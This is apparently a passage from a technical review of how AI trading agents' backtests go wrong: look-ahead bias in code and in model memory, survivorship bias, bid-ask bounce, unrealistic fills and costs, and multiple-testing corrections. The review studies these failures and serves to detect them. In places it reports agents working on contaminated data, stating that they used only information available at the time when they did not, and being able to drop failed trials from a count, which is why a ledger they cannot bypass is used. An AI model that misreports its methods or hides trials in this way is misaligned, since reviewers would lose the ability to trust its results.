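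The researchers enforced this with a program rather than relying on the agents. The program traced which day's data each of 3,897 candidate signals read and cleared all but 210, which were the entire output of one run by muse-spark-1.3. The agent had written a filter to remove untradable shares but applied it to the same day's data instead of the previous day's. Every signal therefore depended on a closing price from later that day.

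At the final stage, when the agent had to choose which signals to submit, it ran its own check and reached the same conclusion as the program. By then it had spent seven rounds using contaminated results to decide what to try next. The benchmark removed all ten signals that would have counted, and the run scored zero. Agents were instructed to copy an earlier signal's code before modifying it, which may have helped the faulty filter spread. If the agent had tested the filter in the first round, it would have lost only one round of work.

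The other 27 runs had no detected look-ahead, a much better record than in the sessions that Cao and colleagues graded. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was tested in both studies, failed the look-ahead check in seven of its 30 sessions in Cao and colleagues' study, though some of those sessions may have been incomplete. It produced no flagged signal in its seven runs in Zhang and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to the setting, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the data, a programming framework and a written guide to which data an agent may use at which moment, whereas the agents in the other study had to arrange all of this themselves. The program that traced the code can also miss some indirect ways of reading data, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether changing future rows altered the signals. They describe the result only as "no evidence of look-ahead found".

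The benchmark also compared how well agents and simple rules chose among the agents' own signals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agents' choices scored 35.9 on average. Choosing the single signal with the best score on the earlier data would have scored 41.0, and a fixed rule that collected several good but dissimilar signals scored 48.4. The comparison was not quite fair to the agents, because their instructions penalised frequent trading but the scoring did not. They also submitted fewer than two signals per run on average, against nearly four for the fixed rule, and a combination of dissimilar signals usually has a steadier return than any one of them.

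### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

Agents routinely check some things, above all whether their code runs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *BacktestBench* that this is weak evidence of a correct answer. They gave 23 models fully specified trading strategies and a database of Chinese share prices, and compared the models' answers with a reference program's. The agent rewrote its database query until it ran and returned some data, then debugged its Python code until that ran too.

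Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested but now an old one, answered 67% of all questions correctly and 52% of those with numerical answers, such as a return or a Sharpe ratio. Kimi Linear 48B, a weaker model, wrote queries that ran 99% of the time, but fewer than half of them fetched the right data, and only 0.19% of its numerical answers were correct.

Some of the errors in Gemini 3 Pro's code were easy to overlook. In one case, the model left the starting capital out of the series of portfolio values, which removed the first day's return but didn't stop the program from running. Suppose a portfolio starts at 100 and ends the next three days at 90, 99 and 99. Its daily returns are −10%, 10% and 0%, for an average of zero. Without the starting value, only the last two returns are counted, and the average becomes 5%.

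Over a year of data, one missing day usually matters far less. The benchmark accepted a numerical answer only if it was within 0.001 of the reference, so it counted trivial discrepancies along with serious ones. Its 52% therefore does not mean that half of such backtests would mislead an investor. The benchmark also told agents to base each trade on the previous day's data, so it could not test whether they would do so unprompted. Wang and colleagues measure whether an agent can calculate a result correctly, which is a precondition for noticing a false one. An agent cannot recognise an implausible Sharpe ratio if it has computed the ratio wrongly. The Sharpe ratio was one of the two measures that models got wrong most often, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 13% of the questions about it correctly.

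The error may also be in code the agent didn't write. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports two look-ahead errors in evaluation code inherited from earlier trading-research agents. The code calculated information coefficients over the whole sample instead of the declared test period, so the feedback that guided the search included future data. It also had a broken date filter, which caused it to score models on their training data. An agent in such a system could check every line of its own code, find nothing wrong, and still select signals using future prices.

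Li and colleagues found the errors by reviewing the inherited code, then retested two of the earlier systems on a corrected version. Among the large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, both systems trailed the index after costs in all four configurations. Li and colleagues did not run the same test with the errors left in, so the size of the original distortion is unknown.

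## Errors that reading the code cannot reveal

A backtest can be wrong even if every line of its code is right. The language model's training data may include text about the test period, the price file may leave out companies that failed, or the recorded prices may be ones nobody could have traded at. The code looks the same with or without such an error, so an agent has to examine the model, the data or the market to find it.

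### What the model already knows

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as about 318%. Suppose a language model in a backtest has to classify the headline as good or bad for the share price. The model may answer "good" because a large loan helps a struggling company, or because its training data included articles about the jump. The backtest counts the prediction as correct in both cases.

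The test from the previous section, which changes all later prices and recalculates the signal, would not catch this. The model's answer would stay the same because the outcome is stored in its weights, not in the price file. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls the bias "invisible to data-pipeline audits".

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, look for it by asking the model about the outcome directly. Their date-only recall query gives a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share closed up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". It sees no headline or accounts, so it has nothing to reason from except what it learned in training. The researchers read off the probability the model gives each answer and add the two that name a direction:

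$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}.$$

The Lookahead Propensity is a score that is near one when a model commits to a direction and near zero when it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

Across company news from 2012 to 2023, about 23% of the scores were 0.95 or higher and 42% were close to zero. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and none of the 7,806 scores for 2024 reached 0.0001. The remembered direction predicted actual returns only in the half of the sample with the higher scores. So the score seems to measure memory rather than a general habit of guessing.

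A high score shows that a model could use its memory, but not that it does. To test for use, Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is the best forecast from the information available at the time, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that this information could not predict. $L_t$, which the score measures, is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that memory affects its forecasts.

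A forecast contaminated by memory misses only a fraction $1-\gamma L_t$ of the surprise, instead of all of it. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the forecast for a fully memorised day ($L_t = 1$) misses half of the surprise, so its squared error is a quarter of the error for a day the model has not memorised at all. If $\gamma$ is zero, memory does not affect the error. Greater accuracy on days with a higher $L_t$ is therefore a sign that memory is leaking into the forecasts.

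The researchers coded the model's verdict on each headline as +1, 0 or −1. Where the score was zero, a one-step higher verdict was associated with a 0.14 percentage point higher next-day return. Where the score was one, the return was 0.30 points higher per step. The difference between these two estimates had a t-statistic of 3.64.

The size of the price moves could also explain this pattern. The press writes most about days with large moves, so a model probably remembers those days best. A correct verdict would then come with a larger return on high-score days even if the model had not used its memory. Gao and colleagues note that the pattern disappears in 2024, but by then every score was almost exactly zero, so there was hardly any variation to test.

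The verdicts themselves still predicted returns in 2024, by 0.44 points per step, about twice the average for 2012 to 2023. If memory had produced most of the earlier result, we would expect a drop instead. The increase may only reflect different news in that one year, but the model still seems to have some real skill at reading headlines.

### Hypotheses chosen with hindsight

An agent that writes trading rules and leaves the forecasting to code can still benefit from memory when it chooses which rules to test. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models economic data as published in a given month and asked for eight trading hypotheses. Some prompts showed the true date, some hid it, and others gave a false date 66 months away from the true one.

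All six models from the 2026 generation became more pessimistic about crisis months, relative to calm years, when the date was shown. They also leaned towards hypotheses that suited a crisis when data from a calm month was falsely dated to the financial crisis. An agent could therefore propose a bearish rule for September 2008 because its training data covers what happened that month, and then test the rule with code that has no errors.

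An agent could also run such a check itself using Jia's method. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities required to calculate the Lookahead Propensity, so Jia asked the recall question 20 times and counted the answers. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19 to $30. An agent would have to audit every model that contributes to the backtest, including any cheaper model it calls to classify headlines.

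### How much memory adds to a backtest

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading-agent designs on Nasdaq-100 shares. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The study compared six months of 2021 with six months of 2024, chosen because the market rose by similar amounts in both (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period.

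The researchers also altered the news and prices given to the agents. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, depending on the agent. This is consistent with the agents relying on memory, although a fixed bias in favor of Nvidia would produce the same result.

Six months is a short time to measure a Sharpe ratio. By the arithmetic in the first section, luck alone typically shifts an annualized ratio measured over six months by about 1.4. The five agents also shared one model, one market and the same two periods, so their results are far from independent. The comparison had no control group of strategies that could not rely on memory.

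*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) provides an example of such an error. It ran an open-source trading agent with several models on five large technology companies in 2021 and 2024. It compared them with simple rules and with Pitinf, a commercial family of models that its makers designed to contain no information from after January 2020. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the same five shares, in percentage points.

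| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models lost 15 to 22 points of their advantage, but random trading, which uses no memorized data, also lost 10. A fall after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of memorization on its own. The comparison with Pitinf is more persuasive because all three sizes of Pitinf held steady. But the agents rebalanced only once a month, so each result comes from about six decisions on five shares.

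A larger benchmark from November 2026 suggests that a model can remember a period without profiting from it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on a rally, a bear market and a crash. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual shares had moved in 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is compatible with zero.

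Yet showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' names did not improve its forecasts. No agent in any of the 91 trading runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and three common investing styles would explain. In Gao and colleagues' notation, $L$ was high but $\gamma$ appears to have been small.

Wang's results do not rule out a modest benefit from memory. The return not explained by exposures has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year in a typical run, so an extra 5 points from memory would usually go undetected. Wang also warns that the finding may not apply to agents asked other questions. An agent therefore has to measure the effect on its own task, rather than reject a backtest on evidence of recall alone or clear one because its return is modest.

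### Testing a model on a past it does not know

The most reliable remedy is to test only on data from after the model's training cutoff, but this period is short. If the training data ended six months ago, a strategy needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach a t-statistic of 2. By the time several years of clean data exist, a newer model with a later cutoff has usually replaced the one under test. An agent that can search the web also needs a safeguard against retrieving articles written after the simulated date.

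The cutoff itself is uncertain. Jia estimated it from the month in which each model's recall collapsed, and found that it fell up to eight months before the vendor's stated date. A test that starts after the vendor's date is still safe if the real cutoff was earlier, though it leaves out some usable months. But a before-and-after comparison split at that date would count those clean months as contaminated, which makes the effect of memory look smaller than it is.

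Telling a model to ignore later events does not work well. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a study in which a model reading company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk, even when instructed to ignore later knowledge. The survey also cites research which found that, on a typical day, models treat some economic data as available before its release. An agent's statement that it used only information from the time is therefore poor evidence that it did.

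Hiding names and dates works better but doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang replaced company names with codes, dates with day numbers and prices with an index starting at 100, and also masked well-known executives and products. But Ren and colleagues report that models have worked out the hidden details from small clues.

The gap between a named and an anonymous test does not cleanly measure remembered look-ahead, because removing names also affects the model's behaviour in other ways. In one early experiment in the survey, GPT-3.5's reading of headlines earned higher returns with the company names removed, even in a period that the model might have remembered. Its general associations with the companies had apparently distorted its reading more than its memory had helped. In Wang's runs, agents that saw real names held more of the market.

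A third option is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and scored each of 61,290 news items twice, with the model from the year before the item and with the 2024 model. A portfolio that followed the scores had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 with the prior-year models and 3.65 with the 2024 model. The 2024 model's memory of the test period therefore added something, but most of the apparent skill at this task did not depend on it.

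This remedy limits what the models can do. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and answers about 23% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. It can sort headlines into good and bad, but it could not plan research or write a backtest. Pitinf-Large, with more than 500 billion parameters, might avoid this problem, but the only evidence so far is the small experiment in the table.

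Li, Wang and Ma keep the ordinary model and try to remove the effect of what it has memorized. At each step of an answer, their method runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to draw out memorized information, then lowers the score of whatever scores highly in the second run. Across five models, the largest average cut in returns for 2010 to 2020 was 67%. It is hard to tell whether the correction removes too much or too little, because nobody knows what the returns would have been without memorization. The method also needs access to the model's internal scores, which an agent running on a commercial service may not have.

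### Companies missing from the data

Suppose that 100 companies trade at the start of a year. Ninety of them gain 10%, and the other ten lose 80% before the exchange delists them. An investor who held equal amounts of all 100 earned

$$\frac{90 \times 10\% + 10 \times (-80\%)}{100} = 1\%.$$

The average gain is 10% in a file that contains only the companies still trading at the end of the year. The code that computes this average is correct, and it would return the correct answer of 1% if the file included the companies that stopped trading.

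The distortion can be much larger for a rule that selects troubled companies. Suppose that twenty shares fall from 100 to 50, after which ten recover to 100 and ten become worthless. Buying all twenty at 50 earns nothing on average, because the gains on the first ten cancel the losses on the others. A file of survivors contains only the ten that recovered, so an agent testing the rule on that file would find that every share bought after a crash doubled.

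For a rule that bets against troubled companies, the error understates profits instead, because the file leaves out the shares that went to zero, which would have been its most profitable trades.

Gencay's backtests choose shares from a fixed, current list of 453 large US companies, only eight of which stop trading during the period. A company that was large in 2017 and failed in 2020 is probably not on the list, however heavily people traded it at the time. A reviewer who read the selection code would find nothing wrong with it. Every 21 trading days, it picks the 200 companies on the list with the highest recent trading volume, using only information available at the time.

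Gencay discloses this and argues that the study's main conclusion, that no strategy discovered by a language model passed its tests, is safer because of it. Stocks of surviving companies tend to rise, so the list should inflate the strategies' results. With the missing companies included, the strategies would presumably have done worse.

This argument is sound for a strategy that buys shares that have fallen, as the study's best discovery did. It is weaker for strategies that buy recent winners and bet against recent losers, because betting against the missing failures would have added to their profits. The list also inflates the returns of the buy-and-hold portfolio that Gencay uses for comparison. So the bias probably supports the conclusion overall, but not for every strategy in the study.

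Wang's benchmark, which uses 56 companies that are large today, shows how big the effect can be. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2026, when the list was nearly up to date, the same portfolio earned 11.4% and the fund 12.1%. Some of the 2020 gap may come from the equal weighting, but no investor at the start of that year could have known which companies would be on the list.

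An agent whose purchases beat the index can easily look skilled, even if the shares it sold did almost as well. The shares that Wang's agents bought beat the index fund by 1.01 percentage points over the next twenty trading days, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The shares they sold beat it by 0.94 points. Almost everything on the list beat the index, so an agent that examined only its purchases would have concluded that it could choose shares well.

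Wang dealt with this by swapping each traded share for a random one from the same list and sector. An agent could run that comparison without new data. It wouldn't recover the missing companies, but it would show how much of the return came from the list. An agent should also count the companies in its file that stop trading before the period ends. If a file covers hundreds of companies over ten years and none of them disappears, somebody has probably removed the failures. For the companies that do disappear, the agent needs to check that the file includes the final loss, since a price series that stops a week before a bankruptcy leaves out most of the decline.

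### Prices at which nobody could trade

Suppose a share's value, its bid of 99.95 and its ask of 100.05 all stay constant for a day. Buyers and sellers arrive at random in equal numbers, so half of the recorded trades are at each price.

A backtest on these trade prices tests the rule "buy after a trade at 99.95 and sell at the next trade". The next trade is equally likely to be at 99.95 or 100.05, so its average price is 100.00, and the rule appears to earn 0.05 per share. A real trader would have to buy at the ask of 100.05 and sell at the bid of 99.95, losing 0.10 per share.

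This effect, known as bid-ask bounce, can look like a very strong signal. In the example, the correlation between one price change and the next is −0.5, compared with about 0.03 for a typical genuine signal. Real price movements weaken this correlation, but over seconds or minutes it can still be much stronger than any true effect.

An agent that has quotes as well as trades can use the midpoint comparison from the first section to diagnose the problem. In the example, the midpoint is always 100.00, so the profit disappears at the midpoint, which shows that the signal was only bounce. If a profit remains at the midpoint but disappears at the bid and ask, the signal predicts a real price change that is too small to trade profitably. An agent that has only trade prices cannot tell these cases apart and should report that limitation.

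Stale prices cause a similar error. Suppose a rarely traded share last trades at 50.00 at two o'clock, and good news then lifts the whole market by 2% before the close. The file records a closing price of 50.00, and the first trade the next morning is at 51.00. A rule that buys shares that lagged the market appears to earn 2% overnight. But at the close, nobody who had seen the news would still have sold at 50.00. To catch this, an agent has to check when the last trade occurred and what the quotes were at the time of the supposed purchase.

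Option prices raise the same concern. Many options trade rarely, so researchers often fill the gaps with prices from a formula. Zhang treats these modelled prices as a separate category. In the current version of Zhang's system, evidence from real quotes has to pass its own test, and the program may not substitute a modelled price for a missing quote.

### Filling an order at the signal's own price

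A backtest also needs an assumed price for each order. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) observes that many studies of trading agents assume, without discussion, that orders fill completely at the closing price the agent has just seen. A trader who needs the closing price to decide usually cannot also trade at it, because the market has closed.

Wang measured how much this can add to a backtest's returns, using headlines from 2026. The rule bought a share for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next. It lost 0.067% per trade when the backtest used each headline's publication time and traded at the next market opening.

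Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. If a company reported good results at 16:05, for example, the first backtest would buy its shares at the 16:00 price. The program's logic can be consistent, since it matches news to prices by date, and only the publication times show that the news came after the price.

The price at which orders are filled seems to matter more than early access to the news. Wang also let trading agents see the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next opening price. The agents gained nothing measurable, because that price already reflected the news.

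An order may also be filled only in part, or not at all. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), long delays in stress tests of trading agents cut the share of orders filled to 61%. The unfilled orders are rarely a random sample. An order to buy at 99.95 is most likely to be filled when the price is about to fall, and to go unfilled when it is about to rise. A backtest that fills every such order therefore includes winning trades that the trader would not have made.

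Xue measured the combined effect of such assumptions by recording agents' decisions in a simulated market and replaying them under two sets of rules, one that filled every order immediately and one that added a delay, a limit on order size and higher costs. The stricter rules lowered the average return by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the original figure, and the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth.

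Replaying the same decisions isolated the effect of the fills. When Xue ran the agents afresh under each set of rules, they made the same sequence of decisions in only 20% of the pairs, so differences in behaviour would also have affected the results. The simulation covered just 24 days of a rising market, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. An agent could still use the method, since it only has to save its trades and reprice them under less generous assumptions.

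### Costs that nobody measured

Zhang's list of failures also includes "Costs assumed, not measured". Two candidate strategies failed a test that doubled their trading costs, although nobody had measured the original costs. An overnight trade in S&P 500 index options went to its final test, on holdout data reserved for that single use, based on costs recorded on one night. The trade failed, and the system could not use that holdout to test it again.

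One of Zhang's campaigns shows how a result can depend on a few cents. The strategy sold a put option on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and bought a cheaper one as insurance, both expiring the same day. The strike prices were $5 apart, which limited the possible loss. Zhang assumed a total trading cost of 0.5% of that $5, or 2.5 cents per share. After this cost, the strategy earned an average of 2.8 cents a day in the first period and 3.6 cents in the second.

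If the true cost were 5 cents, the profits would shrink to about 0.3 and 1.1 cents. Zhang estimates that the strategy would start to fail some of the tests it had passed once the cost rose to somewhere between 2.5 and 5 cents. Whether the backtest describes a usable strategy therefore depends on the true cost, which is not in the price history and cannot be found by reviewing the code.

Assuming trading costs that are too high can also make a good strategy fail a backtest. Xue cites a study of $1.7 trillion of real institutional trades that found costs about a tenth of common academic estimates. The two candidates that failed Zhang's doubled-cost test may have been worthless, or the assumed cost may have been too high even before it was doubled.

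Zhang's system now reports each strategy's break-even cost, the cost at which its profit disappears, and requires measured costs before anyone opens a holdout. An agent can calculate the break-even cost from the backtest alone, and a reader can use it to judge a signal without trusting the researcher's cost assumption. Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna to score the tone of each day's headlines, and the scores had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked shares changed every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have erased the gain.

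### Few tests of whether agents notice

Very little research tests whether agents catch these market artifacts. The closest evidence comes from Ulesov and colleagues, who planted flaws that included unrealistic fills and costs. Without a list of possible flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash found five of six such cases in code and five of six in prose. It also wrongly flagged a sound backtest for unrealistic costs, citing a line that charged 0.1% per trade plus half the gap between bid and ask.

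Those flaws, like the ones in the survivorship cases, were visible in the text that the model read. A reviewer can recognise a line of code that fills every order at the close, but nothing in a file of trade prices labels half of the movements as bid-ask bounce, and a list of companies doesn't show which ones were left out.

Several benchmarks make agents trade under realistic conditions. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), for instance, replays real order books with fees and a gap between bid and ask prices. But it scores agents on profit, so an agent that loses money may have overlooked these costs, or may have understood them and forecast badly.

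A direct test could keep the code fixed and change only the data. One agent would receive a complete list of companies and another the same list without the ones that failed. In a second version, one agent would receive midpoint prices and another trade prices. Each test would check whether the agent with the flawed data asks for the missing companies or quotes before it reports a profit. To test for look-ahead from the model's memory, researchers could run the same backtest on periods before and after the model's training cutoff and check whether the agent mentions the difference unprompted.

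## Correcting for the number of strategies tried

A backtest with sound code, complete data and realistic prices can still mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over five years, luck typically moves its measured annual ratio about 0.45 (1/√5) above or below zero. About one such strategy in ten scores above 0.57, and one in a hundred above 1.04.

Bailey and colleagues give a formula for the expected best score among $N$ independent strategies with no skill, tested on $y$ years of data:

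$$E[\max] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $Z^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. One worthless strategy in $N$ exceeds the first of the two levels, and one in about $2.7N$ exceeds the second. For 100 strategies, the levels are 2.33 and 2.68, their weighted average is 2.53, and dividing by √5 gives 1.13.

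| Independent strategies with no skill | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 |

If someone tries 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data, the best one will have a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. For comparison, the US stock market's long-run ratio was 0.49. About 44% of searches of that size would reach 1, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they warn that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with that ratio.

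The remedy is to compare the winning strategy with the best result luck would produce, rather than with zero. The econometrician Halbert White did this in 2000 with his reality check, which *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes as a forerunner of today's corrections. The test resamples the actual history many times, removes each strategy's average profit, and records the best score in each resampled history. If the real winner beats nearly all of those scores, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test uses the same resampled dates for every strategy, so it accounts for strategies that rise and fall together. But it needs every strategy's full series of returns and a lot of computation.

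### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a simpler test. The first step is to compute a luck threshold:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

This is the same formula, with the observed spread of scores in place of the theoretical one. $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies in the search.

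The second step is to compare the winner with that threshold, taking account of how precisely the data measure its Sharpe ratio:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

$T$ is the number of returns, both Sharpe ratios are per period, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The denominator uses the skewness $s$ and kurtosis $k$ of the returns to adjust for those that do not follow a bell curve. For example, a strategy that sells insurance against crashes earns small, steady profits and occasionally loses a lot. Its returns have negative skewness, which enlarges the denominator and makes a good record weaker evidence.

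The best strategy an agent found in Gencay's main experiment had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, and the luck threshold was 1.21. If we ignore skewness and kurtosis, we can multiply the gap of 0.48 by √5 to get 1.07, and $\Phi(1.07)$ is 0.86. This matches the published value, which is below the usual bar of 0.95.

The bar is strict. If all 102 strategies in that search had been independent and worthless, the best would have reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in only about 1% of searches. The strategy needed about 1.95 to pass, which luck alone would produce in fewer than one search in a thousand. A strategy passes only if its true Sharpe ratio probably exceeds the luck threshold, and one with a moderate true ratio of 0.8 would almost always fail. A deflated value of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean that luck is the most likely explanation.

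### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio evaluates the strategy that a search selected, while the probability of backtest overfitting evaluates the search itself by checking whether the strategies it selects still outperform the others on data not used to select them.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16. They choose the best strategy on half of the blocks, then find its rank on the other half. They repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 12,870 splits with 16 blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other half.

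For example, suppose four strategies earned these profits over four years:

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary backtest would select A. There are six ways to choose two of the four years. In the three that include year 1, A ranks first in the chosen years and last in the remaining two. In the other three, B ranks first in the chosen years and second in the remaining two. The probability of overfitting is therefore three in six, or 50%.

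Bailey and colleagues also tested 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month, varying the day it buys or sells, how long it holds, and when it cuts its losses. On about four years of random prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real effect to the first days of each month, the best version had a ratio of 1.54, and the probability fell to 13%. A researcher who saw only the Sharpe ratios could hardly have told the two cases apart.

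The statistic uses only ranks, so it can mislead in both directions. If all the strategies are equally profitable, the winner's rank on other data is random, and the probability is high even though any of them would make money. If nearly all the strategies lose money, a winner can keep its rank by losing less than the others, and the probability is then low.

### Why the count must come from a ledger

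Both statistics depend on a complete list of trials. If a report on Gencay's search had mentioned only five of the 102 trials, with the same spread of scores, the luck threshold would have fallen from 1.21 to 0.57. The deflated Sharpe ratio would have risen from 0.86 to 0.99, and the same strategy would have passed easily.

The estimated probability of overfitting has the same problem. Bailey and colleagues warn that leaving out failed strategies makes overfitting look less likely, and that adding hopeless ones also biases the estimate, because the winner then easily beats the median. An agent could unintentionally do either, by deleting the output of failed runs or generating many poor variants.

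An agent can't reliably count the strategies it has tried from memory, because it may have lost the start of a long session or divided the work among several other agents. Gencay instead sends every strategy through a single evaluation program that records each one in a trial ledger, so the agent cannot run an unrecorded backtest.

A ledger needs to record returns as well as the number of trials. *VST* (2026), a study of agents that exchange trading signals, selected the best 20 of 852 portfolios but stored only a summary Sharpe ratio for each. It therefore could not compute the skewness and kurtosis that the full correction requires. Calculating the probability of overfitting requires the return series of every trial, including the failures.

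It is not always clear what counts as a trial. When the AQuA system described earlier tests a signal in both directions and keeps the cleaner result, it has run two trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials in its ledger, but most of the entries were measures other than Sharpe ratios, such as information coefficients. It still used all 545 to deflate the Sharpe ratios of its main trading strategies.

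With only 139 days of test data, the luck threshold was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, far above what any of the strategies achieved. Even a very good strategy would have failed on such a short history. Counting every measurement prevents researchers from hiding trials, but it probably overstates how many strategies competed to be the best.

### An agent's discoveries after the correction

In Gencay's main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US shares, using a fixed set of tools that could not use future data. The ledger contained 102 strategies: the 99 valid proposals and a few reference strategies. The agent saw results only for 2017 to 2021.

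Its best strategy bet against recent price moves and took account of unusual trading volume. The strategy's ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares, but it fell to 0.18 in the period from 2022 to 2025. Over those four years, the strategy earned 4.7%, while holding the shares earned 40.8%.

The deflated Sharpe ratio had indicated a problem, but the probability of overfitting was only 1%, because most of the other strategies lost money and the winner kept its rank among them. The later result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14. A true ratio of 1.69 is therefore very unlikely, but the strategy may still have had some value.

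Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, which tried a wider range of ideas. Its best strategy had a ratio of 0.44 in the search period and a deflated value of 0.18, and lost 29% on the later data.

Five shorter runs with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials, all produced the same kind of strategy, which trades when a price breaks out of its usual range. None of the five strategies passed the correction, with deflated values between 0.15 and 0.29, but all of them made money on the later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70.

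The strategies with the lowest deflated values later did better than the one that nearly passed. This may be chance, since luck typically moves a four-year ratio by about 0.5. A low deflated value means the evidence for a strategy is weak, but it does not mean the strategy will lose money. The five runs also don't count as five separate confirmations, because they used the same model, shares and dates, and three of them produced nearly identical strategies.

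Two passive portfolios did pass the tests in another experiment, which used 39 funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. Their Sharpe ratios were reliably above zero over nine years of later data. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23, and this time the probability of overfitting, at 80%, had predicted the failure. A portfolio with random weights earned 23% over the same nine years, so a profit on later data is also weak evidence unless it is compared with the returns expected by chance.

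### A leak that passes every test

Gencay also planted a strategy that trades on the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00.

The correction could not detect the leak. It uses the strategy's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their scores, and none of these indicates when the information behind a trade became available. A leak that improves returns nearly every day looks like very strong evidence of skill. The leak also works in every block of the history, so the strategy stays in first place and the probability of overfitting is low. More data would make the false result look more certain. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a backtest is correct, so it would miss errors such as wrong trading costs or the use of unavailable data.

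A much smaller leak, one that raised a worthless strategy's ratio to 2, would also pass the threshold in the 102-trial search.

A leak can also change which other strategies pass, so Gencay kept the planted strategy out of the ledger. Including it would have widened the spread of scores enough to raise the luck threshold from 1.21 to almost 9. The planted strategy would still have passed, but every strategy without a leak would have failed. In a real search, nobody could take this precaution, because nobody would know which entry to remove.

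### Signals that survived strict filters

Agents do better when they have more data to work with. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a list of 66 accounting variables and 24 operations for combining them into signals, and tested the signals on US shares from 1963 to 2024. The agent worked for seven rounds on each of eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, and saw its results after every round.

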